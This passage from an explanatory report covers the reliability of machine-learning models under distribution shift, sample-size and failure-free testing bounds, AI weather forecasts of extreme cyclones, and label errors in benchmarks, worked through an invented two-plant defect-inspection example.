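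A search like that could succeed by chance, so the correlation was measured on models not used in the search. It stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. In PACS, a collection of photographs and artwork, the largest such subset held only 250 of 3,929 images. The correlations also don't measure how many points of accuracy a patient group would lose, although models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

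*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a test can reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut only if it includes a change that makes the shortcut harmful. Most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they lack such a change. If surgical ink is associated with cancer at both the old clinic and the new one, a model that uses the ink scores well at both. The correlation between the two accuracies is then real, but it can't be used to predict accuracy at a clinic without ink.

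### Reweighting examples and rescaling probabilities

Importance weighting is a remedy for covariate shift. Ordinary training minimises the average loss under P, when the average under Q is what matters. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the two are related by

E_Q[loss] = E_P[w(x) × loss], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The developer estimates w(x), multiplies each training example's loss by it and trains the model as usual. In the example, each shiny photograph from Plant A gets a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each matt one gets 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The method also requires every kind of input at Plant B to occur in the training data. Weighting cannot prepare the model for yellow light if every lamp at Plant A is white. Weighting also adds no information. Among 10,000 photographs from Plant A, about 100 show shiny parts and only two of those parts are defective, so the model would have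 to learn what a crack on a shiny part looks like from two photographs, each counted ten times.

For label shift there is a simpler correction that needs no retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a part is defective given its photograph are

odds(defective | x) = [p(x | defective) / p(x | good)] × prior odds,

where the prior odds are those of any part before the camera sees it. Under label shift the expression in brackets stays the same, so the odds at the new plant are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two plants' prior odds. The prior odds are 1 to 49 at Plant A and 1 to 199 at Plant B, and their ratio is 49/199, or 0.246. A probability of 0.50 at Plant A means odds of 1. At Plant B the odds become 0.246 and the probability 0.246/1.246, or about 0.20.

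The correction calibrates the probabilities but doesn't make the model better at distinguishing good parts from bad, because the ranking of the parts stays the same. If the plant flags parts above 0.50, a part now needs an original score of about 0.80 to be flagged, so the system will raise fewer false alarms and miss more defects.

The correction works only if each class looks the same at both plants, the original probabilities were right at Plant A, and somebody knows the defect rate at Plant B. An engineer can estimate that rate without labels from the share of parts flagged, which equals 0.95π + 0.03(1 − π) for a defect rate π. But if dust on the lens raises the false alarm rate from 3% to 3.4%, the system flags 3.86% of parts, the formula gives a defect rate of 0.93% instead of the true 0.5%, and the correction turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.32 instead of 0.20. Even a small change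 in appearance can make a method designed only for label shift inaccurate, so a labelled sample from Plant B is the safer source for the defect rate.

### Training for the worst group and for invariance

Distributionally robust optimisation over groups, or Group DRO, changes what training tries to achieve. Write θ for the model's parameters and g for a group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas Group DRO solves

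min over θ of max over g of E[loss | g].

At each training step, Group DRO puts more weight on the group with the largest loss. Of the two models above, ordinary training would favor model 1 because its average accuracy is higher, while Group DRO would favor model 2 because its worst-group accuracy is 85%, compared with 60% for model 1.

Group DRO needs training data labelled by group, and the labelled groups must include those on which the model performs badly in use. A large model can also fit every training group almost perfectly, so that no group stands out as the worst even though the model still makes errors on new cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the method therefore depends on heavy regularisation, meaning limits on how closely a model may fit its training data. In Koh and colleagues' tests, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, still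 far below the overall accuracy of 92.2%. It brought no gain on the other nine datasets, most of which involve places or sources absent from training.

Invariance methods try to make a model ignore whatever differs between environments, such as plants or hospitals. They minimise

average loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In CORAL, the penalty grows when the means and covariances of the model's internal features differ between environments. In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), it grows when the best final classifier on top of those features differs between environments. The reasoning behind IRM is that lamp colour, say, might go with defects at one plant and with good parts at another, so a model that used it would need a different classifier at each.

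This works only if the shortcut's relationship to the label differs between training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this on the tinted digits of Coloured MNIST, where accuracy collapsed when the correlation between colour and label was reversed in the test. Adding a training environment with the correlation in its original direction didn't help, but adding one with the correlation reversed brought the worst result close to the typical one.

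Matching the features can also remove information needed for accurate classification. If the features had exactly the same distribution at both plants, any classifier built on them would flag the same share of parts at each. A classifier that made no errors would flag 2% at Plant A and 0.5% at Plant B, so one built on perfectly matched features must make some errors. Koh and colleagues found that these penalties can lower performance considerably. IRM scored 15.1% on the animal photographs, compared with 31.0% for ordinary training, and CORAL scored 59.5% on the tissue images, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training.

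### Adapting to the new site and pretraining more broadly

With labelled examples from the new site, a developer can retrain the model on old and new data together, as in the wheat comparison. Test-time adaptation uses only unlabelled inputs and adjusts the model as they arrive. A common objective is to maximise

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. The second term rewards confident answers, which helps only if most of the model's first guesses are right. The first rewards a balanced spread of answers over the classes. At Plant B, where 99.5% of parts are good, it would push the model towards calling half of them defective unless the developer replaced it with the true proportions.

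The latest gains are small. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports an adaptation method of this family that beats the strongest earlier one by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points on four variants of ImageNet. Adaptation can also reduce performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested a tabular model pretrained on artificial tables that change over time, which was meant to help it cope with drift. Across 14 datasets, every shift that harmed the standard model also harmed the adapted one, which did measurably worse on three datasets. Each update also creates a new configuration that needs testing.

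Broader pretraining is meant to help by including data that resembles the new conditions, and it sometimes does. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy under shift for the animal photographs, but not for satellite images. It made results at the new hospital no more predictable. More data is also not always better. *CLIMP* (2026) describes an image-and-text model with a different internal design that reached 49.8% on ImageNet-O, one of five variant test sets, compared with 42.3% for a CLIP model trained on a collection 167 times as large.

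Model design also affects how much performance is lost on tabular data. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut connected regions out of the training data of 40 regression datasets and tested models inside the gaps. A model that adds up smooth functions of single inputs and pairs of inputs lost less performance than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees (p = 0.006). However, the gaps were artificial, and an algorithm chose them to be hard.

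Pretraining also makes results harder to interpret. When Salaudeen and colleagues ran pretrained image-and-text models on their difficult subsets, the positive correlation returned. They decline to call this robustness because the models' training data may have included both the familiar and the shifted images, or neither.

### Specialised methods against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that many reported gains came from unequal experimental conditions (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Their testbed, DomainBed, covers seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing the final model. Under equal conditions, carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best methods on every dataset. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model, because developers rarely have labels from the new site to guide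 that choice.

One reply is that the evaluation is unfair. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that DomainBed's protocol does not account for pretrained weights, which may leak information about a supposedly unseen test domain into the model. The other reply is that ordinary training looks good because the benchmarks are misspecified and seldom penalize reliance on shortcuts.

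Tan and colleagues' experiment bears directly on that second reply, because their test reverses the shortcut. They compared ordinary training with 17 alternatives on three text datasets, giving each the same tuning budget. Ordinary training and most of the alternatives did badly. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.57 for both ordinary training and Group DRO, and 0.59 for IRM. Downsampling, which discards training examples until label and source are no longer correlated, did best at 0.65. Repeating the rarer examples instead gave 0.64. Koh and colleagues similarly attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on toxic comments to the extra sampling of small groups in their implementation.

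The critics of the benchmarks are probably right that standard tests make ordinary training look better than it is, but most of the specialised methods have not proved better on harder tests. As of 2026, the best-supported first step is to balance the training data, if the developer knows which cue to balance. Even then, accuracy can remain low. In predicting deaths in hospital, downsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 0.37 to 0.47, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Tan and colleagues studied only text, with two sources at a time and one direction of shift.

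### Floors for named groups and shifts

Since no method protects against shifts in general, a requirement has to name the ones that matter and set a limit for each. An overall catch rate of at least 93% would let model 1 into Plant B with its 40% of missed shiny defects. A better requirement, again with invented limits, might read:

> At Plant B, the installed model shall catch at least 93% of defective matt parts and at least 85% of defective shiny parts, and shall flag at most 4% of good parts of either finish. It shall meet the same limits with lamps at 80% of nominal brightness, and again with yellow lamps. The company shall report each result separately, and an average does not count as a pass.

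Model 1 fails this requirement under any light, and model 2 passes under normal lamps. A model that passes under dim lamps still needs a separate test under yellow ones. Tan and colleagues also recommend testing at several strengths of a shift, which at the plant would mean dimming the lamps to 90%, 80% and 70% to see how steeply the catch rate falls.

Each performance floor needs its own test cases. If 0.5% of parts at Plant B are defective and one in ten is shiny, 10,000 parts will include about five that are both. That is too few to distinguish a catch rate of 85% from one of 60%.

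## How much data are needed to train a model and to show that it is reliable?

Five defective shiny parts are too few to train or test a model. More training examples can improve the model, while more test examples give a more precise estimate of its failure rate. A company can have enough data for one purpose and not for the other. A model pretrained on millions of photographs may learn to spot cracks from 50 examples, but even if it then catches all 50 cracks in a separate test, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%.

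### Learning curves and rare classes

To estimate how many training examples a model needs, an engineer can train it on larger and larger subsets of the data and plot its error on held-out cases. The result is a learning curve, which often has roughly the form

error(n) ≈ e + b × n^(−c),

where n is the number of examples, e is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and c come from fitting the curve. Suppose the inspection model misses 11% of defects after training on 100 defective parts, e is 3% and c is 0.5 (invented figures). Each fourfold increase in n then halves the part of the error that data can remove. The miss rate falls to 7% with 400 defective parts, 5% with 1,600 and 4% with 6,400.

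For a rare class, n is the number of examples of that class. Collecting 1,600 defective parts means inspecting 80,000 parts at Plant A and 320,000 at Plant B. Another 100,000 photographs of good parts would do little to reduce the miss rate. The curve also applies only if the extra data come from the same process as the original data, so it can't show how much photographs taken under a different lamp would help.

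### A sample-size calculation

A model trained on too few examples overfits, which means it fits coincidences in its training data along with real patterns. Overfitting makes predicted probabilities too extreme, with values too close to 1 for people at high risk and too close to 0 for people at low risk. Medical statisticians have worked out sample sizes that limit overfitting in clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from predictors such as age and blood pressure.

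An old rule of thumb requires ten events (patients with the outcome) for each parameter to be estimated. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, replace this rule with four calculations and use the largest answer. One of their examples is a model with 30 candidate parameters for predicting pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that affects about 5% of women in the target population.

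| What the sample must achieve | Women needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points | 73 |
| Keep the average error in predicted probabilities to 0.05 | 544 |
| Keep the correction for overfitting to 10% | 5,249 |
| Keep the model's apparent fit within 0.05 of its true fit | about 1,800 |

The third calculation sets the requirement. Its formula is

n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)],

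where P is the number of candidate parameters. S is the factor by which the analyst would have to multiply the fitted effects to undo the overfitting, so a 10% correction means S = 0.9. R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains, in a version whose maximum is only 0.33 when 5% of people have the outcome. Riley and colleagues assume that the model explains 15% of what it could, which gives R² = 0.15 × 0.33 = 0.05. Then

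n = 30 / [(−0.1) × ln(1 − 0.05/0.9)] = 5,249.

That sample would include about 263 women with pre-eclampsia, or 8.75 per parameter, slightly fewer than under the old rule. For a model of recurrent blood clots, the same method requires 23.1 events per parameter, more than twice as many as the old rule. If 5,249 women are too many to recruit, the researchers can consider fewer predictors. With 20 parameters, they would need 3,500 women.

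The first calculation needs a narrower margin of error when the outcome is rare. A margin of 5 percentage points is very wide for a risk of 5%, and far too wide for Plant B, where eight parts would be enough to estimate a defect rate of 0.5% to within 5 points. To estimate it to within 0.1 points, an inspector would have to label about 19,100 parts. Plant B needs roughly the same number to rescale the model's probabilities reliably, since that correction depends only on the defect rate. Retraining the whole model would require many more defects than those parts contain.

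Techniques that pull extreme predictions back towards the average reduce overfitting, but they don't remove the need for data, because the analyst has to estimate the strength of the pull from the same small sample. Riley and colleagues point out that this estimate tends to be too low when a model looks excellent by luck, so the correction is least dependable when it is most needed.

Many researchers never calculate how large a sample they need. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review, cites an earlier finding that 67% of prediction studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

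### From regression to machine learning

The formula was made for regression, where someone chooses each parameter to include. Machine learning methods usually estimate far more parameters from the same predictors. Riley and colleagues cite evidence that such methods may need more than ten times as many events per predictor as regression, and can remain unstable with over 200 events per predictor. But the formula doesn't work for a neural network such as ResNet-50, the image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues retrained with different seeds. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so with R² at 0.1 the formula would require about two billion photographs, yet the network reached 76% accuracy after training on a little over one million. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much data are needed when the training method limits how freely the parameters can vary.

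*A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with simulation, which works for any training method. The researcher starts with a reference model, which is a working guess at the true relation between predictors and outcome, and an artificial population with a realistic mix of patients. The computer draws a training sample of the proposed size, trains a model on it, tests that model on the whole population, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the average shortfall in performance compared with training on unlimited data, and the assurance, which is the probability that a single sample will produce an acceptable model. For example, a team might require a 90% chance that the model's AUC is less than 0.025 below what unlimited data would give.

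Assurance matters because a team trains on only one sample, which may be an unlucky one. Martin, Riley and colleagues, who studied how much overfitting varies between samples, note that the older criteria control it only on average. Researchers can also use the simulation to estimate performance for each subgroup. Its weakness is that the reference model requires them to assume how predictable the outcome is before they collect the data that would show this.

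### Substitutes for training data

Developers who can't collect enough examples borrow information from somewhere else, and each way of borrowing rests on an assumption about the source.

Transfer learning starts with a model trained on a large dataset and adjusts it using a small one. It assumes that features useful for the first task are useful for the second. The strongest recent evidence for this approach comes from weather forecasting. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and about 10 megabytes of expert records covering nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were wrong by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble (a set of simulations run side by side). It also forecast storm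 intensity better than a specialised American regional model. Training on both sources at once helped more than training on the weather data first and the cyclone records afterwards. The result is encouraging for anyone with a small dataset, but the conditions were unusually good because both sources describe the same atmosphere. They are more closely related than, for example, everyday photographs and images of cracks in metal.

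TabPFN and similar foundation models for small tables use another kind of borrowing. Their developers generate very large numbers of artificial tables from random rules and train a network to predict the missing answers. This approach assumes that the real table resembles some of the artificial ones. The network still needs some labelled rows from the real table, and these must come from the right population, as Loza and colleagues' tests showed.

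A simulator can produce examples that nobody has recorded. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) describes using high-resolution physics models to generate training data on extreme weather, which is too rare and too local for global datasets to capture well. The developer then has to assume that the simulator is accurate for these rare events, with few observations to check it against.

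Synthetic examples can also come from altering real ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to find small changes to the initial weather that would make the storm turn west into the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm was stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses. Such a storm is plausible only to the extent that the weather model is accurate for storms it was never checked against.

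At Plant A, an engineer could paste drawn cracks onto photographs of good parts. If the pasting leaves a faint edge, the model may learn to detect the edge, and a test on more pasted cracks would not reveal the mistake. The defects in the test set should therefore all be real, even if some in the training set are not.

### Learning the extremes from ordinary cases

Substitutes matter most when the dangerous cases are missing from the data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of a weather model, FourCastNet, to test whether it could apply what it learned from weaker storms to stronger ones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

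Cyclones are graded from Category 1 to Category 5, and lower central pressure means a stronger storm. The researchers started with global weather data from 1979 to 2015 and made five training sets:

- the full data;
- the data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removes roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the data with a quarter removed at random, but with the strong storms kept;
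- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic only;
- the data without strong storms in the Western Pacific only.

They trained five models on each of the five sets and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. In the main comparison, the models made 5,100 forecasts for each version of the training data.

The models trained without any strong tropical storms failed to forecast one. Category 5 storms in these data have pressures below 970 hPa, but the forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in training, the models predicted that it would weaken. Models trained on a random three quarters of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the failure was not caused simply by having less data.

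Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, because all the models were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of strong storms. A forecaster using the model trained on reduced data would have seen good scores for years and then received a moderate forecast for a devastating storm.

Models trained without strong storms from one ocean did much better, because they could learn from those in the other. For three of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the model trained without strong storms from that region matched the fully trained one. The training data still contained deep low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but these form by a different mechanism and didn't help. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* studies a related case, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which the AI model GraphCast forecast well. Plant B should therefore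 look for severe defects at other plants where the same kind of press produces them.

Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of event. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the same weakness in three other models without altering their training. They collected every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a location broke the record set in the training years. The AI models were mostly better than the leading physics-based model across all weather, but worse on the records at nearly every forecast length. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near the old record. A physics-based model has no such limit because its equations also apply to unprecedented weather.

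Newer models, which forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one, are only a partial improvement. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) compared several of them with the leading physics-based ensemble. The best, FGN, forecast position better than the ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it still underestimated the strongest winds. The rarity of such winds may not be the only reason, because the main training data also understate cyclone winds. These models were trained on storms of every category, so their success doesn't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet.

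### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases and the tester runs n independent trials. The probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, a clean test is strong evidence that the true rate is lower than p. The condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the number of trials n, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a limit of 1%, the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, the test takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine.

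Suppose a quarter of the defects at Plant A are severe, so that 0.5% of all parts have a severe defect. In a trial, the system catches all 20 severe defects. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 for the miss rate p gives 13.9%, so the true miss rate could still be about one in seven. A system that misses 5% of severe defects has a 36% chance of catching 20 in a row.

To find 299 severe defects instead of 20, the company would have to inspect about 59,800 parts (six days of production), including those the system passed. It could save most of that work by taking severe defects from its archive, because the miss rate among defective parts doesn't depend on how common they are. But if the archive consists of parts that earlier inspectors caught, it will contain too few of the defects that are hard to see.

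A test that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A system that misses 0.5% of severe defects, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. The tester can instead plan 473 trials and allow one miss. The tester has to choose before the test begins, because extending it after a miss until the system passes means the result no longer carries 95% confidence.

In medicine, small datasets are a problem for testing models as well as for training them. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024), many studies that test a model on new patients are too small to give reliable results.

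### Driving and flying

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the distance a self-driving fleet would have to cover at 95% confidence, and how long 100 cars would take, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

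| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

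The last row allows a 20% chance that the test will fail to show that a safer fleet is safer. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance required for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. A larger fleet in ordinary service collects miles much faster, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk the test was meant to measure. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone. Their argument is much weaker for crashes and injuries, which happen often enough to measure.

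Software that controls an aircraft has to meet stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in ten billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average to appear.

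They also examined whether fixing bugs would lead to the required reliability sooner. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the researchers found and removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years of testing. Each fault is rarer than the last, so it takes longer to find. The argument covers conventional software with a fixed specification, but reliability is no easier to show for a learned model, because retraining changes the system instead of repairing one known fault.

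### Four ways around the bound

Testers can still support a strong claim, because the bound applies to someone who observes a system from outside and knows nothing else about it. Each of the usual replies to the bound adds some knowledge about the system.

Stress testing adds knowledge of where failures are likely. Pan and colleagues distinguish running a system through more tasks in less time, feeding it harder or corrupted data, and putting it in harsher surroundings. The results lead to an overall failure rate through

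failure rate = sum over conditions of (share of cases × failure rate in that condition).

Suppose 1% of severe defects appear under dim lamps, and the system misses 10% of those. These misses add 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. A few dozen trials under dim lamps would expose the problem, whereas a random sample would need about 3,000 severe defects to include 30 under dim lamps. Testing each condition separately therefore takes fewer trials, but calculating the overall miss rate from the results requires knowing how often each condition occurs, and the calculation omits any condition that nobody listed.

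Running trials faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system with one input a day meets the flight requirement, if each trial takes a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. At Plant A, a computer can replay a day's photographs in minutes, but this doesn't provide new examples of severe defects.

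Simulation is very good for finding failures but much weaker for proving that none remain. Testers can run billions of simulated trials, but the resulting bound on the failure rate holds only for the simulated world. To apply it to the real world, someone has to show that the simulator includes the events that cause rare failures, which are the events with the fewest records.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new trials needed. In Bayesian statistics, the tester starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. A prior worth 200 failure-free trials cuts the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 trials to about 100. The earlier evidence must come from the same system under the same conditions, and a model retrained with a new seed hardly counts as the same system. For very low failure rates, the conclusion depends almost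 entirely on the prior. For example, 10,000 hours of testing add almost no support to a claim of one failure per billion hours.

Software researchers disagree more about how far to pursue such numbers than about the arithmetic. Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that a figure won't be practical in every case, but shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case and warns that engineers who never try may miss chances to reduce risk. A figure is practical for an inspection system with a limit of 1%, and the company has no good reason to omit it.

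Layered safeguards reduce the reliability that has to be shown for each layer. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, their outputs are put to a vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be as high as 1%. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Confirming independence for a very reliable system would take as long as testing the whole system.

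Learned models are even more likely to fail together, since they often share training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI weather models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, and Pan and colleagues report that AI agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. Two cameras at Plant A that each miss 5% of defects would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if both missed exactly the same defects, such as hairline cracks.

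A backup simple enough to prove correct supports a better argument. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that the backup has any flaw, and that whether it has one is unrelated to how often the main system fails. The probability that both fail on the same occasion is then at most 1% of the main system's failure rate, even if their failures are not independent. This argument works better for a mechanical cut-off than for a second neural network. The 1% is still a judgement that no practical test can confirm.

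### Subgroups and changed conditions

An upper bound on the overall miss rate is only a weak bound on the rate for any one type of part. If a model catches all 299 severe defects in a test spread equally over ten types, this shows that the average miss rate is below 1%. One type could still have a miss rate of almost 10% if the other nine had none. To show that the rate is below 1% for each type, the company needs 299 severe defects from each.

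At Plant B, suppose that a quarter of defects are severe and a tenth of those are on shiny parts. Finding 299 severe defects on shiny parts would take about 2.4 million parts, or 239 days at 10,000 a day. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If ten defect types all have a true miss rate of exactly 1%, each has a 5% chance of passing with no misses, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Companies that can't collect separate samples should limit the claim to the groups they have tested, or send parts from the other groups to an inspector.

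The trials must also be independent and come from the conditions of use. Ten photographs of each of 30 cracked parts are closer to 30 trials than to 300. And if conditions change, the bound no longer applies. Suppose a fraction s of future cases come from conditions absent from the test. In the worst case the system fails on all of them, and the upper limit becomes

(1 − s) × p + s.

If Plant A uses yellow lamps for one week in a 50-week working year, s is 2%. A test of 299 severe defects under white lamps with no misses then supports a limit of 2.98% for the year instead of 1%. More tests under white lamps cannot bring the limit below 2%, so the plant should test the next severe defects under yellow lamps.

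## What do noisy inputs and wrong labels change?

A test with no misses on 299 severe defects supports a 1% limit on the miss rate only if all 299 parts really are severely defective. If 1% of the parts filed as severe defects are sound, a perfect model will pass them, the tester will count each one as a miss, and the chance of a test with no misses falls to about 5%.

Label noise means wrong answers recorded in training or test data. Input noise is a fault in what the model receives, such as a blurred photograph, a missing reading or a sensor stuck at one value. Either kind can be random or systematic. Random errors have no pattern and tend to cancel out, while systematic errors go in the same direction each time the same circumstances recur. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, gives an example of five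 air-quality sensor readings that were all too low, by 0.62 micrograms per cubic metre on average. Taking more readings would not remove that bias. Gaps in the data can also be systematic, as when a thermometer drops out whenever a machine overheats and so misses the readings an engineer most needs.

Systematic label errors do more harm in training than random ones. If inspectors mislabel 5% of photographs at random, about 95% of similar photographs still have the right label, and a model with enough examples can learn it. If the inspectors label every hairline crack as good, the model learns that hairline cracks are good, and more data from the same inspectors only reinforce that error.

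### What random errors do to a score

Suppose a fraction ρ of the labels in a two-class test are flipped at random. A model with true accuracy a agrees with the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ.

With ρ at 5%, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.5%, one with 97% scores 92.3%, and a perfect model scores 95%. The 97% model still scores higher than the 95% model, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8. Anyone who knows ρ can solve the formula for the true accuracy a.

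When defects are rare, a label error rate that barely affects accuracy can make the measured catch rate useless. If 5% of the labels at Plant A are flipped, 190 of the 200 defective parts are still labelled defective, but so are 490 good parts. The system flags 95% of the 190 and 3% of the 490, or about 195 of the 680 parts labelled defective, so its measured catch rate is 29% instead of 95%. The same calculation for Plant B gives 11%.

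### Copying the labellers' mistakes

Random errors leave the ranking of models intact, apart from chance. Systematic errors can reverse it. Take an invented test of 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show hairline cracks that the labellers called good:

| | Errors on the other 950 | Hairline cracks caught | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 20 | 50 | 98% | 93% |
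| Copying model | 30 | 0 | 92% | 97% |

The copying model is worse on both kinds of photograph, yet it scores 4 points higher. It probably learned the mistake from training labels made by the same inspectors. A larger test set would not help, because the same inspectors would mislabel the new hairline cracks too.

### Errors in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspect labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where only a random sample of flagged examples was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. By this measure, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten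 digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches.

The estimate that 6% of ImageNet labels are wrong is low. Experts who spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' five, also found label problems in 16% of the images that the algorithm had not flagged, which puts the total nearer 20%. In more than half of these additional cases, two labels applied to the image, so the recorded label was incomplete rather than false.

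Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it reversed the ranking on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of that reversal is expected because a prediction can't match both the old label and the new one. The audit may also favour the ResNet family because it flagged images where a ResNet-50 disagreed with the label. The rest of the reversal is evidence that the larger models reproduced the labellers' mistakes more often. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if correctable errors made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. Many company datasets could plausibly be that noisy.

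### Answer keys for agents

Newer tests have longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes in the answer key. Tau-bench tests AI agents, models that act through software tools, on simulated customer-service requests. A program compares the agent's actions with an answer key. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the keys against the written policy in *SABER* and found that some broke it. In one retail task, the policy required an exchange to be for a different version of the item, but the key had the agent exchange the item for itself. They estimate that such faults capped scores on the airline tasks at about 70%.

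After the answer keys were corrected and vague instructions clarified, GPT-5's score on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, moving it from last to first among the three models. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3 from 49.3% to 58.5%. The original ranking could have been due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks and the three scores were within 6 points of each other. The corrected scores span about 20 points, a difference that the faulty keys and vague instructions had hidden. The comparison can't separate the effect of better keys from that of clearer instructions.

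In a wider study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues counted 24 of 50 airline tasks as faulty and used only the 26 verified ones. Accuracy rose for all agents. Calibration improved most noticeably, as expected, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency between runs and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty keys do not explain those weaknesses. The best accuracy is 58.8% in Princeton's *Benchmark* listing for all 50 tasks and 83.1% in its listing for the 26, though the two lists may not cover the same agents. The smaller set limits precision, since a score near 83% on 26 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points.

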